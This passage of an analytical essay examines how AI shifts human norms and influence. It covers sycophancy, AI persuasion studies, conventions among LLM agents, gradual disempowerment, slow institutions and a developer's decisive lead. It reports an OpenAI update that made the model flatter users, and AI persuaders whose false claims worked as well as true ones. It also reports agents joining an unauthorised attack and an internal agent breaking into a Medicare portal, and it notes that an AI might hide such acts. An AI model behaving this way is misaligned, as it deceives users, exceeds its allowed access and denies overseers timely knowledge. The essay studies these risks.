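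OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to several changes that had each looked like an improvement. During training, a model receives scores for its answers and becomes more likely to give the kinds of answers that score well. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI thinks the new score weakened the one that had been limiting sycophancy. This resembles copying by payoff, where the payoff is one user's approval of one answer.

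OpenAI's standard tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and went ahead. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. By Sunday its staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday they started to restore the old version, which took about 24 hours.

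| Process | Pace | How the change could be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Older people die and younger ones replace them | About 0.7 points a year with a 40-point gap between newcomers and the people they replace | Later generations would have to hold different views |
| People change their minds across a country | About 1.6 points a year for same-sex marriage, including the effect of replacement | Many people would have to change their minds again |
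| A committed minority tips a small group | Most of the group within one experiment | Another committed minority would have to form |
| A developer updates a model | Every copy the developer runs, in about a day | The developer restores the old version, also in about a day |

Central control let the sycophantic update spread quickly and also made it easy to undo, whereas no government could restore the norms its citizens held a week earlier. But a developer can restore only the copies it runs itself. If it has published a model for download, the downloaded copies stay in use until their owners replace them. Restoring a model also doesn't undo what its users picked up from it in the meantime.

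### How AI changes what people say and think

People pick things up from chatbots, and the most extensive evidence of this concerns words. ChatGPT used some words, such as "delve", far more often than human writers did. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for those words in speech, where people can't paste in chatbot text. They have since extended the work to podcasts published up to April 2026, using software to screen out scripted programmes. This left 737,083 hours of conversation from 824,634 episodes. For each word, they built a comparison from other words that ChatGPT does not favour and whose use had followed a similar trend before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

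Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, the share of science and technology podcasts in which someone said "delve" was about 44 per cent higher than the comparison predicted. The share was about 30 per cent higher in education and business podcasts, and slightly lower in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, although the increase was statistically clear for only 13 of them. Yakura and colleagues found no rise when they ran the same analysis on dates before ChatGPT existed, so the timing is fairly good evidence that ChatGPT was the cause.

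The use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell, ending 15 per cent below the comparison in science and technology podcasts and 35 per cent below it in a sample from all categories. By then newspapers and social media had made the word famous as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. Yakura and colleagues suspect that speakers began to avoid it because they didn't want to sound like a chatbot. If they are right, people first copied a habit from AI without noticing and then formed a norm against it. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" attracted less attention, and their use stayed high.

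An experiment with 496 people supports the idea that the copying is mostly unconscious. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the other synonym 23 per cent of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. The experiment covered a single session, so it shows how a habit could start but not how long it would last.

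AI can shift people's opinions as well as their vocabulary, and opinions matter more. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The assistant influenced both what these participants wrote and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards.

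A group at Cornell University reported two larger experiments in March 2026, with 2,582 participants in all. The researchers preregistered the experiments, meaning they published their plans before collecting the data so that they could not later choose the analysis with the most striking result. People wrote about social issues, including the death penalty and whether people with criminal convictions should vote, while an AI assistant suggested biased ways to complete their sentences. Their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* The shift was about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, according to *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news. Attitudes shifted even among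 people who did not accept the suggested text, and warning participants about bias made little difference.

One possible reason comes from *Reactive Writers* (2026), an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions with an opinionated assistant. Writers normally search their own memories for something to say. With the assistant, they spent more of their effort judging and developing ideas already on the screen. A person can reject a suggestion and still think about the topic it raised.

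These assistants influenced people in passing, whereas *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems that set out to persuade. Across four preregistered experiments, the researchers collected 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, a participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI system or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Some participants had a neutral chat about something else, so the researchers could subtract any change that would have happened anyway.

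AI moved opinions by about 14 points on average, compared with 4.7 for ordinary people recruited online and 8.3 for elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and could win a £1,000 prize. Coaching based on transcripts and practice against the AI didn't significantly improve their results. They matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to messages as short and slow as theirs. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without this limit and about 12 with it. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

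Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 of them re-rated the proposals. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment, AI had raised far more money for charity than professional fundraisers, but about four and a half months later neither group of participants was detectably more willing to give.

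Most of the effect of a persuasive conversation therefore disappears within a year, which fits Hanson's view that arguments seldom change values. The rest could still matter across a population. A single conversation produced a lasting shift of 1.9 points, which would take nearly three years of generational replacement in the earlier example. Such shifts would add up across a country only if AI systems mostly pushed in the same direction, because conversations that argued for opposite sides would largely cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues think the practical effect may depend on how often people talk to AI, and nobody has yet run a comparable experiment in which people do so daily for years.

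For a norm to change, people also have to expect something different from one another, and these experiments measured only what individuals said or thought. Someone who had privately changed their view of the death penalty might still say what their friends expect to hear. Repeated contact with the same AI system could change these expectations in a way that one conversation can't, because each user's friends would also be talking to it. Yakura and colleagues compare this to broadcasting, in which very many people are connected to a few sources. In their simulation, a source that never switched words spread its word much further when it had many connections than when it was placed at random. The well-connected source's word also reached people who had no direct contact with it.

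### How AI agents form norms among themselves

AI agents can also form conventions among themselves without anyone telling them to. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran a version of Centola's naming game with large language models. Each group had 24 agents, all running on the same model. In every round, two random agents each picked a letter from a list of ten, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. An agent could see its last five interactions but wasn't told that it belonged to a group. With three of the four models, the whole group agreed on one letter by about the fifteenth round. Groups of up to 200 agents agreed at a similar speed.

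The groups also favoured some letters over others, even when individual agents had no preference, so a developer who tested one agent on its own would have found no bias. Flint Ashery and colleagues tracked how this happened when agents chose between Q and M. On their first move, agents chose the two letters about equally often. But an agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85 per cent of the time, while an agent that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. This asymmetry makes M slightly more common in the early rounds, and agents then meet it more often and copy it more often.

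The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2 per cent to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the group had settled on. Groups running on Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. A convention that looks settled may therefore be close to collapse, and results from a year-old version of the same model family may be a poor guide to how easily the convention will change.

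In those experiments any agent could meet any other, which is rarely true of real systems. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, restricted who could interact with whom. They simulated up to 100,000 agents using records of how four models respond to every possible memory of recent rounds. The agents chose between two words, such as "he" and "she". When each agent had only four contacts, agreement took up to twelve times as long as when any agent could meet any other. In two of 42 combinations of model and word pair, the sparser network changed which word won.

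Connections mattered even more when a minority tried to overturn a convention. In a network where a few agents had far more contacts than the rest, a committed minority of 16 per cent was enough to overturn a typical convention if its members were scattered at random. The minority needed to be only 3 per cent if its members held the best-connected positions, but 35 per cent if they held the least-connected ones. Someone trying to change the norms of such a population would therefore do best to win over its best-connected members, and anyone trying to protect those norms would need to know who those members were.

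These results come from games in which an agent loses nothing by changing a word, and Passaro and colleagues used models that are no longer current. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* warns that simulations based on language models are still unreliable because the agents behave inconsistently. An agent that readily gives up a letter might still follow a rule its developer trained it to follow, such as not deceiving its user.

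Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, offers a less artificial test, although people directed some of its activity. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) studied its early weeks, when it had about 2.6 million registered agents, and found that the agents influenced one another very little. The average content of the posts soon stabilized, but individual posts remained as varied as before. Agents did not adapt to feedback on their posts or become more like the agents they talked to, and no agent kept a leading position for long. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the agents' lack of a shared memory.

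*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), a later analysis of Moltbook's first eight months, reports that activity there followed many of the statistical patterns of human online communities. That doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, since a group can show such patterns even if its members hardly influence one another. Moltbook's results differ from the naming game's because the game rewarded agents for matching and showed them a record of recent results, while Moltbook gave them little reason to agree on anything.

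Moltbook's agents did sometimes enforce norms. *MoltNet* (2026) cites research in which posts that called for action were more likely than others to draw replies warning against unsafe behaviour. This norm probably came from the agents' developers, who had trained them to be cautious, rather than from interactions on the site. If so, the norms of an AI population may depend more on a few companies' training decisions than on anything the agents learn from each other, and an update could change them overnight.

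Agents can influence each other far more when they work on a shared task. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an unauthorised attack on another company in July.

Hanson counts speed among the differences between the foom story and change across a population. This contrast fits generational replacement, and mostly fits the way people change their minds, but it fits AI populations less well. Agents that share a model may work as a population, serving millions of users on different tasks with no common plan. But when the developer updates the model, they all change together, as a single system would. The norms around people who depend on those agents could then change within a day, even though no system had seized control.

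## How people can lose influence without any sudden event

People could lose influence over decades, as one organisation after another gives AI a job that a person used to do. Nobody would have to plan this, and no AI system would have to seek power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this process could leave humanity permanently unable to shape its own future.

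### Why institutions have needed people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, though not always and not fairly. They see two reasons. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also need people to run, so they have to keep enough people alive, able and willing to take part. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to underestimate because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

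A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas work for pay, and because the customer is paid for working too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of national output, and pay for labour about 60 per cent. Most people live off their work, so firms usually have to make what workers want.

Cultures have depended on people because ideas spread only if people repeat them. A belief that ruins its followers tends to die out with them or lose ground to the beliefs of more successful groups, and this has limited how harmful a lasting culture could be. Governments also depend on people, because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs guards, who can refuse to fire on a crowd.

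AI could remove this dependence. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to work that machines couldn't do. An AI that can do almost any mental work could take over the new jobs too. A firm that kept people in charge would lose customers to faster and cheaper rivals, so even a manager who disliked the change might have to go along with it. People may also stop learning skills they expect AI to replace, and the shortage of skilled people would give employers another reason to use AI.

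AI could also make existing problems worse. Media companies already test which content holds people's attention longest, and AI could search for addictive content much more thoroughly. Experiments have found that AI can shift people's opinions directly.

A failing system can influence the healthy ones that might otherwise correct it. Companies, for example, can influence the governments that might restrain them. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to change policy and public attitudes, and businesses that grow rich by replacing people with AI would have similar reasons to defend the practice.

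If people lost influence in all three systems at once, Kulveit and colleagues expect that they would eventually be unable to command resources or affect outcomes. In the milder version, people stay rich while most economic activity serves purposes they neither chose nor understand. In the extreme version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. This loss of influence could be practically impossible to reverse (lock-in), because strikes, elections and revolts would no longer work.

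### From lost wages to weaker political leverage

A hypothetical country shows how people's loss of economic influence could lead to a loss of political influence. Its government taxes all income at 30 per cent. AI then triples total income but halves total wages.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 30 |
| Profits | 40 | 270 |
| Tax revenue | 30 | 90 |
| Part of tax revenue that comes from wages | 60 per cent | 10 per cent |

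By the usual measures, this country is thriving. The government could replace all the lost wages and still have twice its old budget. But a general strike would once have cut off 60 per cent of its revenue directly, and probably most of the rest, because businesses couldn't make profits without staff. If AI can keep the businesses running, a strike would now cut off only 10 per cent of revenue.

The citizens need the government more than before because much of their income comes from its payments. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that redistribution would solve the economic problem by making people depend on the state at a time when the state had less reason to listen to them. If the government also replaced its police officers and soldiers with AI, it would no longer have to worry about officers and soldiers disobeying. People could still vote, but the government would risk less by ignoring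 or weakening their votes.

The step from money to political rights is the least certain in this chain. Kulveit and colleagues rely partly on the example of rentier states, which live off oil or similar income instead of taxing their citizens and are often less responsive to them. Norway is an exception, because it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners also have considerable political influence in many democracies, although most no longer work. Established rights can therefore outlast the economic dependence that helped create them. But Norway's government still needs workers, and pensioners live among people who work, so we can't infer much from either example about a state that needs almost none of its people.

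### Slow damage with a sudden end

The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't need a crisis. Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University describes a different gradual route that ends in one. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) covers existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or an irreversible decline in humanity's prospects. She calls the risk decisive if an abrupt, large-scale event would cause the catastrophe, as in the foom story. The risk is accumulative if smaller disruptions would build up and weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse that people can't undo.

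Her example, the "perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, fake material has made rational public debate nearly impossible, and internet-connected household devices give attackers an easy way in. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, while political constraints and corporate resistance to taxes have prevented an adequate basic income.

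An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable, and people riot. After years of disinformation, they don't trust one another enough to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

A society in better condition might survive the same attack. The collapse is fast, but its causes build up over many years in which people could have acted. In a decisive catastrophe, by contrast, a single superintelligent system starts and spreads the damage, and nothing in society is strong enough to check it.

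Kasirzadeh answers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity by arguing that today's societies are far more tightly connected. She points to COVID-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains around the world. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble spreads quickly, but economies recovered, so it is weak evidence for a collapse without recovery. Her scenario also requires five conditions to occur together. If they were independent and each had an even chance, that would happen about 3 per cent of the time. Kasirzadeh argues that the conditions make one another worse, which would raise that figure, but her scenario is a thought experiment and she doesn't give it a probability.

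### A shrinking share at two speeds

A simple calculation can distinguish the pace of a gradual loss of influence from its endpoint. Suppose people direct 90 per cent of economic decisions, weighted by the money involved, and AI directs the rest. If both parts grow continuously and the AI-directed part grows 10 percentage points a year faster, the human share after t years is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(0.1t) ÷ 9).

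The human share reaches 50 per cent after about 22 years and 10 per cent after about 44. If the gap in growth rates is 100 percentage points instead of 10, it reaches the same levels after about 2.2 and 4.4 years. In both cases the share keeps falling towards zero, so the speed of change affects only how soon it reaches a given level.

People might not notice a gradual loss of influence, because the part of the economy they direct can keep growing. If it grows by 2 per cent a year and the AI-directed part grows by 12 per cent, people direct about 2.4 times as much after 44 years as they did at the start. But the whole economy is then about 22 times as large, and they direct only a tenth of it.

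The calculation equates influence with directing decisions, but the owner of a company makes few of its decisions and still has influence, because the owner can replace the people who make them. The calculation also assumes that the gap in growth rates stays the same whatever people do. If people slowed the spread of AI once they saw where it was leading, the human share might never get close to zero.

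### Whether people would resist

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh's gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the losses worse but none that limits them. In these scenarios, he argues, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

Jedlička draws on many historical examples of workers opposing new technology. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. American film and television writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded protection from AI. Jedlička expects that people who lose work to AI may organise better than earlier workers did, because many are highly skilled professionals. He also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union, for instance,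 may be better placed than the United States to absorb job losses.

If people resist at their own pace, the speed of AI affects the outcome of the growth calculation as well as the date. Suppose resistance halves the gap in growth rates every ten years. If the gap starts at 10 percentage points, the human share levels off at about 68 per cent. If it starts at 100 points, the human share drops below 10 per cent in a little over five years and then almost disappears, because the resistance comes too late.

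But resistance can also fail. Jedlička grants that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice the problem and organise against it, and they expect those who profit from AI to oppose such efforts with growing resources. Their argument also implies that resistance gets harder with time, since a strike hurts an employer only while the employer needs workers. Resistance would work best early on, when people may have little to complain about. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified, illustrative model, wages rise during the first stage of automation and collapse later, before automation is complete.

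Jedlička also argues that expecting advanced AI could itself cause an upheaval. When enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, people who expect AI to surpass them soon may act before it does. Jedlička calls the result a "social singularity", a sudden break in social life caused by anticipating a technological one. It might stop AI development or set people whose livelihoods depend on AI against people who have lost theirs.

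A slow technological change could therefore lead to a sudden conflict among humans. Jedlička doesn't claim to predict when, and he accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them, and that a government might suppress a revolt and come out stronger. His criticism is a good reason to doubt that people would lose influence smoothly, but a weaker one for doubting that they would lose it at all.

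### Whether owners would keep their influence

People who no longer earn wages might still have economic power if they own the AI systems and the businesses that use them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay presented as rough notes, argues that income from AI would go to human owners by default, and that AI could invest it for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition between systems that are cheap to copy could push those wages down, and governments could tax whatever was left. The owners would also remain the main customers, so companies and media producers would still have to please them.

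Shareholders already profit from businesses they know little about. In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one participant said they had very little sense of what their stocks were doing. Another agreed, but saw no massive gap between what shareholders want and what companies do.

The best-known reply is Beren Millidge's 2025 essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*. Millidge accepts that humanity might live well off its investments, but doesn't think ownership is enough to keep power when technology changes fast. As Kulveit and colleagues report, he cites the English landed aristocracy, who were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

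Owners can become richer and still fall behind the rest of the economy. Suppose a family's investments grow by 5 per cent a year in an economy that grows by 30 per cent. After 20 years the family is more than two and a half times as rich, but its wealth relative to the economy has fallen to about a seventieth of what it was. Unlike the aristocrats, a modern family could have an AI move its money into the fastest-growing businesses, but that helps only if those businesses accept outside investors.

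Property also depends on a state that protects it. This is already true, but a worker who loses their savings can still earn a wage, whereas someone who lives entirely off investments would have nothing to fall back on. The proposal to tax AI has a similar weakness, because it assumes citizens can still get their government to act for them.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* says power will probably concentrate among a small number of people, and doesn't claim that ownership would protect everyone. It gives a rough guess that this, or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals, is about ten times as likely as all humans losing power to AI that does what its developers intend. Whether a few people keep power or none do matters for humanity as a whole, because those few might still share their wealth or change course. But a worker who owns no shares would lose most of their influence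 either way.

### Whether honest advice would prevent it

If developers make AI aligned, meaning that it does what its user wants and tells the truth, a president or chief executive could ask it whether a decision would make them lose control, and refuse to go ahead if the answer was yes. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the people who run the leading states and AI companies should be able to agree on limits, because there are only a few dozen of them, they deal with one another repeatedly, and they would have AI to help them negotiate.

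The essay also questions whether giving decisions to AI means losing control, since an aligned AI might carry out a person's wishes better than that person could. This is a fair point, because people who can still change the outcome by changing their instructions have kept their influence, however few decisions they make themselves.

*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* is much less optimistic. It treats the loss of human control as the baseline, even if each AI is aligned with its user and developer, because people would voluntarily give AI more and more power.

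Competition is one way people can gradually lose influence. Suppose two companies start at the same size. Managers at the first approve every major decision, and the company grows by 5 per cent a year. The second leaves those decisions to AI and grows by 8 per cent. After 25 years, the second company is twice as large. An honest adviser would warn the cautious managers that they were falling behind, but the managers couldn't solve the problem alone. They would need an agreement with their competitor or a law that bound both companies. A few dozen leaders might reach such an agreement, although each would be tempted to break it.

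Whom the AI serves also matters. An AI that faithfully serves a ministry won't necessarily help a citizen limit the ministry's power, and large organisations can usually afford better systems than individuals.

People may not want honest advice. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a hypothetical society in an attempt to make the strongest case against its own position. Most people in this society choose AI systems that flatter them and play down long-term dangers, and they take warnings from others as attacks on their status.

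Even a person who wants good advice could become dependent on it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models this mathematically by comparing what a person could have achieved with no adviser to what they can expect to achieve after taking advice for some time, with both judged by the person's original goals. Under the model's assumptions, as the adviser's influence grows, the person can secure less by ignoring it, even if their goals haven't changed. A benevolent adviser makes up for some of this loss, so the advice may still be worth having, but the person has more to lose if the adviser stops being benevolent. The model includes no data on how often this happens.

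### What the evidence shows so far

Economic statistics show little sign of gradual disempowerment so far. Kulveit and colleagues report that labour's share of American output has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. They retrieved the data in December 2024, before the large gains in AI of 2025 and 2026, so the figure is mainly a baseline. They expect wages to hold up until automation is well advanced, so a stable share today wouldn't refute their argument, and the argument will be hard to test with wage data until then.

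Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest more direct measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. The closest thing to this is Anthropic's index of the work that Claude leads, which rose sharply in 2026. But the index covers only research and development at one company, and an AI developer is likely to give work to AI sooner than a hospital or a tax office would.

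Counting delegated tasks could be misleading. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, argues that deferring to AI isn't a problem in itself, but becomes one if it leaves people with a distorted view of reality or with value judgements that aren't really their own. If teams of people and AI systems did better than people working alone, but their work reflected human values less well, important parts of the economy and culture could move away from those values even with a person involved in every decision. To detect this, researchers would have to find out what people would have chosen without the AI, and whether they could still change their minds.

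## Which people and institutions keep influence at each speed

People and institutions lose influence when they respond too late to change the outcome. Faster AI progress makes this more likely, especially for slow institutions such as legislatures. It can also give the leading developer a much bigger advantage over everyone else.

### How slow institutions fall behind

An institution's response time is the time it takes to notice a change, decide what to do and put the decision into effect. If the response time is D and AI capability doubles every T, capability grows by a factor of 2^(D/T) before the response takes effect.

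Suppose a legislature needs two years to pass a law and bring it into force. If the economy doubles every 15 years, Hanson's figure for the present, it grows by about 10 per cent in that time, and the law applies to much the same world that the legislators debated. But at METR's seven-month doubling time, the tasks that AI can complete become about 11 times as long in two years. With a four-month doubling time, they become 64 times as long.

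| Response time | Growth if T = 15 years | T = 7 months | T = 4 months | T = half a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | almost none | 1.02 times | 1.04 times | 1.4 times |
| Three months | 1.01 times | 1.35 times | 1.7 times | 64 times |
| Two years | 1.1 times | 11 times | 64 times | growth would hit a limit first |

The half-month column describes a pace that a strong software feedback loop might reach for a while.

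These factors show how out of date the information behind a response is, which matters more for some rules than for others. A list of dangerous abilities needs constant revision as AI models improve, while a law that lets inspectors test any model stays useful.

Institutions could also use AI to work faster. If AI made a legislature eight times as fast, a law that used to take two years would take three months. But if AI progress also sped up eightfold, so that capability doubled every half month instead of every four months, capability would still grow 64-fold before the law took effect. Some delays are hard to shorten. Elections usually follow a calendar, and people affected by a law need time to read the proposal and object to it.

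### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, during the negotiations, and the Act became law in 2024.

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) sets out how the rules then took effect in stages. Bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to fine them only on 2 August 2026, about 63 months after the proposal. If capability doubles every seven months, it grows about 500-fold in that time.

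The EU's rules for "high-risk" AI systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit and policing will not apply until December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices will not apply until August 2028. The EU postponed these dates in July 2026, partly because technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up national authorities. The delay also affects which systems the law covers, because a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly.

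The Commission acted much faster once it had its new powers. It can now evaluate models and restrict market access (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November, the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

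A regulator can respond within weeks if a legislature has already spent years writing the necessary law. But checking an answer takes longer than asking the question, and the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

### The Medicare portal breach

Even a government that can act quickly must first know that something has happened. In June 2026, OpenAI was researching medical spending with an internal AI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent broke into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events that followed, using emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

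OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. It began the review because of the July attack on Hugging Face, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, so without that unrelated incident it might have found the breach much later or never. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Agency staff found the email about 36 hours later, began checking it after the weekend and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

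Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, 97 days after it happened. OpenAI first told the Australian government about it 83 days after it happened. OpenAI said it had not reported the breach as soon as it discovered it because it was "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long' to reveal*. The government had also failed to notice the breach, and Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

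In 83 days, capability grows by about 60 per cent if it doubles every four months, and more than 40-fold if it doubles every half-month. The Australian government could have completed its own part of the response much faster and still been almost three months late.

The breach did little damage. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had viewed patient records, and it might have sent a more urgent warning if the incident had been more serious. But a more serious incident could involve an AI system that hides what it has done, or a developer with more to lose from admitting what happened.

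The information reached the developer first, then a government agency, then the prime minister's office, and then the public. The emails and messages reached parliament only on 23 November, after a senator asked for them. Any new AI safety law would come in 2027 at the earliest.

### Why speed favours executives

The political theorist William Scheuerman has long argued that speed favours the executive over the legislature. His *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004) starts from the separation of powers, which assigns quick action to the executive and careful deliberation to legislatures and courts. When social and economic life speeds up, more problems seem to need an immediate answer, and the executive is best suited to give one.

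Scheuerman's essay *Globalization and Exceptional Powers* describes how legislatures in almost all rich liberal democracies lost power during the twentieth century, while executives and administrative agencies gained broad, poorly defined authority to make rules that legislatures would once have made. Scheuerman thinks the weakness of democracies is a much older problem than the recent globalisation that other writers blamed for it, because capitalism has been shrinking distances and speeding up life for a long time.

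Wars and the growth of welfare states also strengthened executives in the twentieth century, so speed is unlikely to be the only cause. But the mechanism he describes fits a fast takeoff well. If a government had three weeks to react to a dangerous AI system, a president could issue an order, but a legislature could do little more than approve it.

A legislature can keep some influence by deciding in advance what the executive may do. The AI Act, for example, limits the Commission's fines and specifies what developers have to disclose. A vague emergency law would let the executive act just as fast but give legislators much less control over the result.

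### What each stakeholder can still affect

The table compares seven groups of stakeholders at three speeds. Capability doubles every 15 years in the slow case, every seven months in the medium case and every half-month in the fast case. The response times for courts, voters and workers are rough estimates based on ordinary legal timetables, election cycles and labour disputes.

| Stakeholder | Typical response time | Slow | Medium | Fast |
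|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' leaders | Hours to weeks | Products and prices, within limits set by others | Which models to release, restrict or withdraw | Whether to continue, and what goals to give the next system |
| Executives | Days to weeks, once they know | Most policy, subject to checks by other branches | Emergency orders and government contracts | Whether to shut down or seize data centres, if they know in time |
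| Regulators | Weeks to months with existing powers | Detailed rules, with regular revisions | Inspections, fines and access to the market | Mainly safeguards they required beforehand |
| Legislatures | Two to five years | The whole legal framework | General powers for regulators, since detailed rules soon go out of date | Mainly through laws already in force |
| Courts | Days for an urgent order, years for a final ruling | Rights, liability and precedent | Urgent orders, since final rulings concern outdated systems | Perhaps one urgent order |
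| Voters | Up to four or five years | Who governs, over many elections | Who governs next | Nothing, unless an election comes at the right time |
| Workers | Weeks to organise a strike, years to retrain | Wages, training and how employers use AI | How AI enters workplaces that still need them | Little, except for staff at developers and data centres |

Voters' influence depends on timing more than the other groups' does. An 18-month takeoff that starts at a random point in a four-year term has a better than 60 per cent chance of ending before the next election. Even if an election does fall in that period, it might come before voters can see what is happening.

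When change is fast, some workers have much more influence than others. A strike by shop assistants would hardly affect a takeoff, but a walkout by a few hundred engineers could delay one if the developer still needed them. Those engineers would lose this influence once AI could do their jobs.

The table also shows each group as if it acted alone, which is rarely the case. A court can stop a minister from acting, and a worried employee can warn a regulator months before an inspector would notice the problem. One way to keep slow institutions involved is therefore to protect the people who can tell them what is happening.

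### What a lead is worth

While slow institutions fall behind, the leading developer may pull ahead of its rivals. If a developer is L months ahead and capability doubles every T months, its systems are 2^(L/T) times as capable as those of the next developer. A four-month lead makes them about 2 per cent more capable if capability doubles every 15 years, twice as capable if it doubles every four months, and 256 times as capable if it doubles every half month.

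Bostrom calls a large enough lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace (2014) summarizes his argument that a faster takeoff makes such an advantage more likely because it widens the gap between projects. In some of Bostrom's historical examples, the leading project was only a few months to a few years ahead of the next.

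The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that even a fairly gradual takeoff could produce this advantage. He started from the claim that a great power with technology 30 years ahead of everyone else's could have conquered the world at several points in the last 300 years. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast as during the Industrial Revolution, he reasoned, a lead of about four months to three years would be enough. He put the chance that one project could gain such an advantage at 30 per cent or more.

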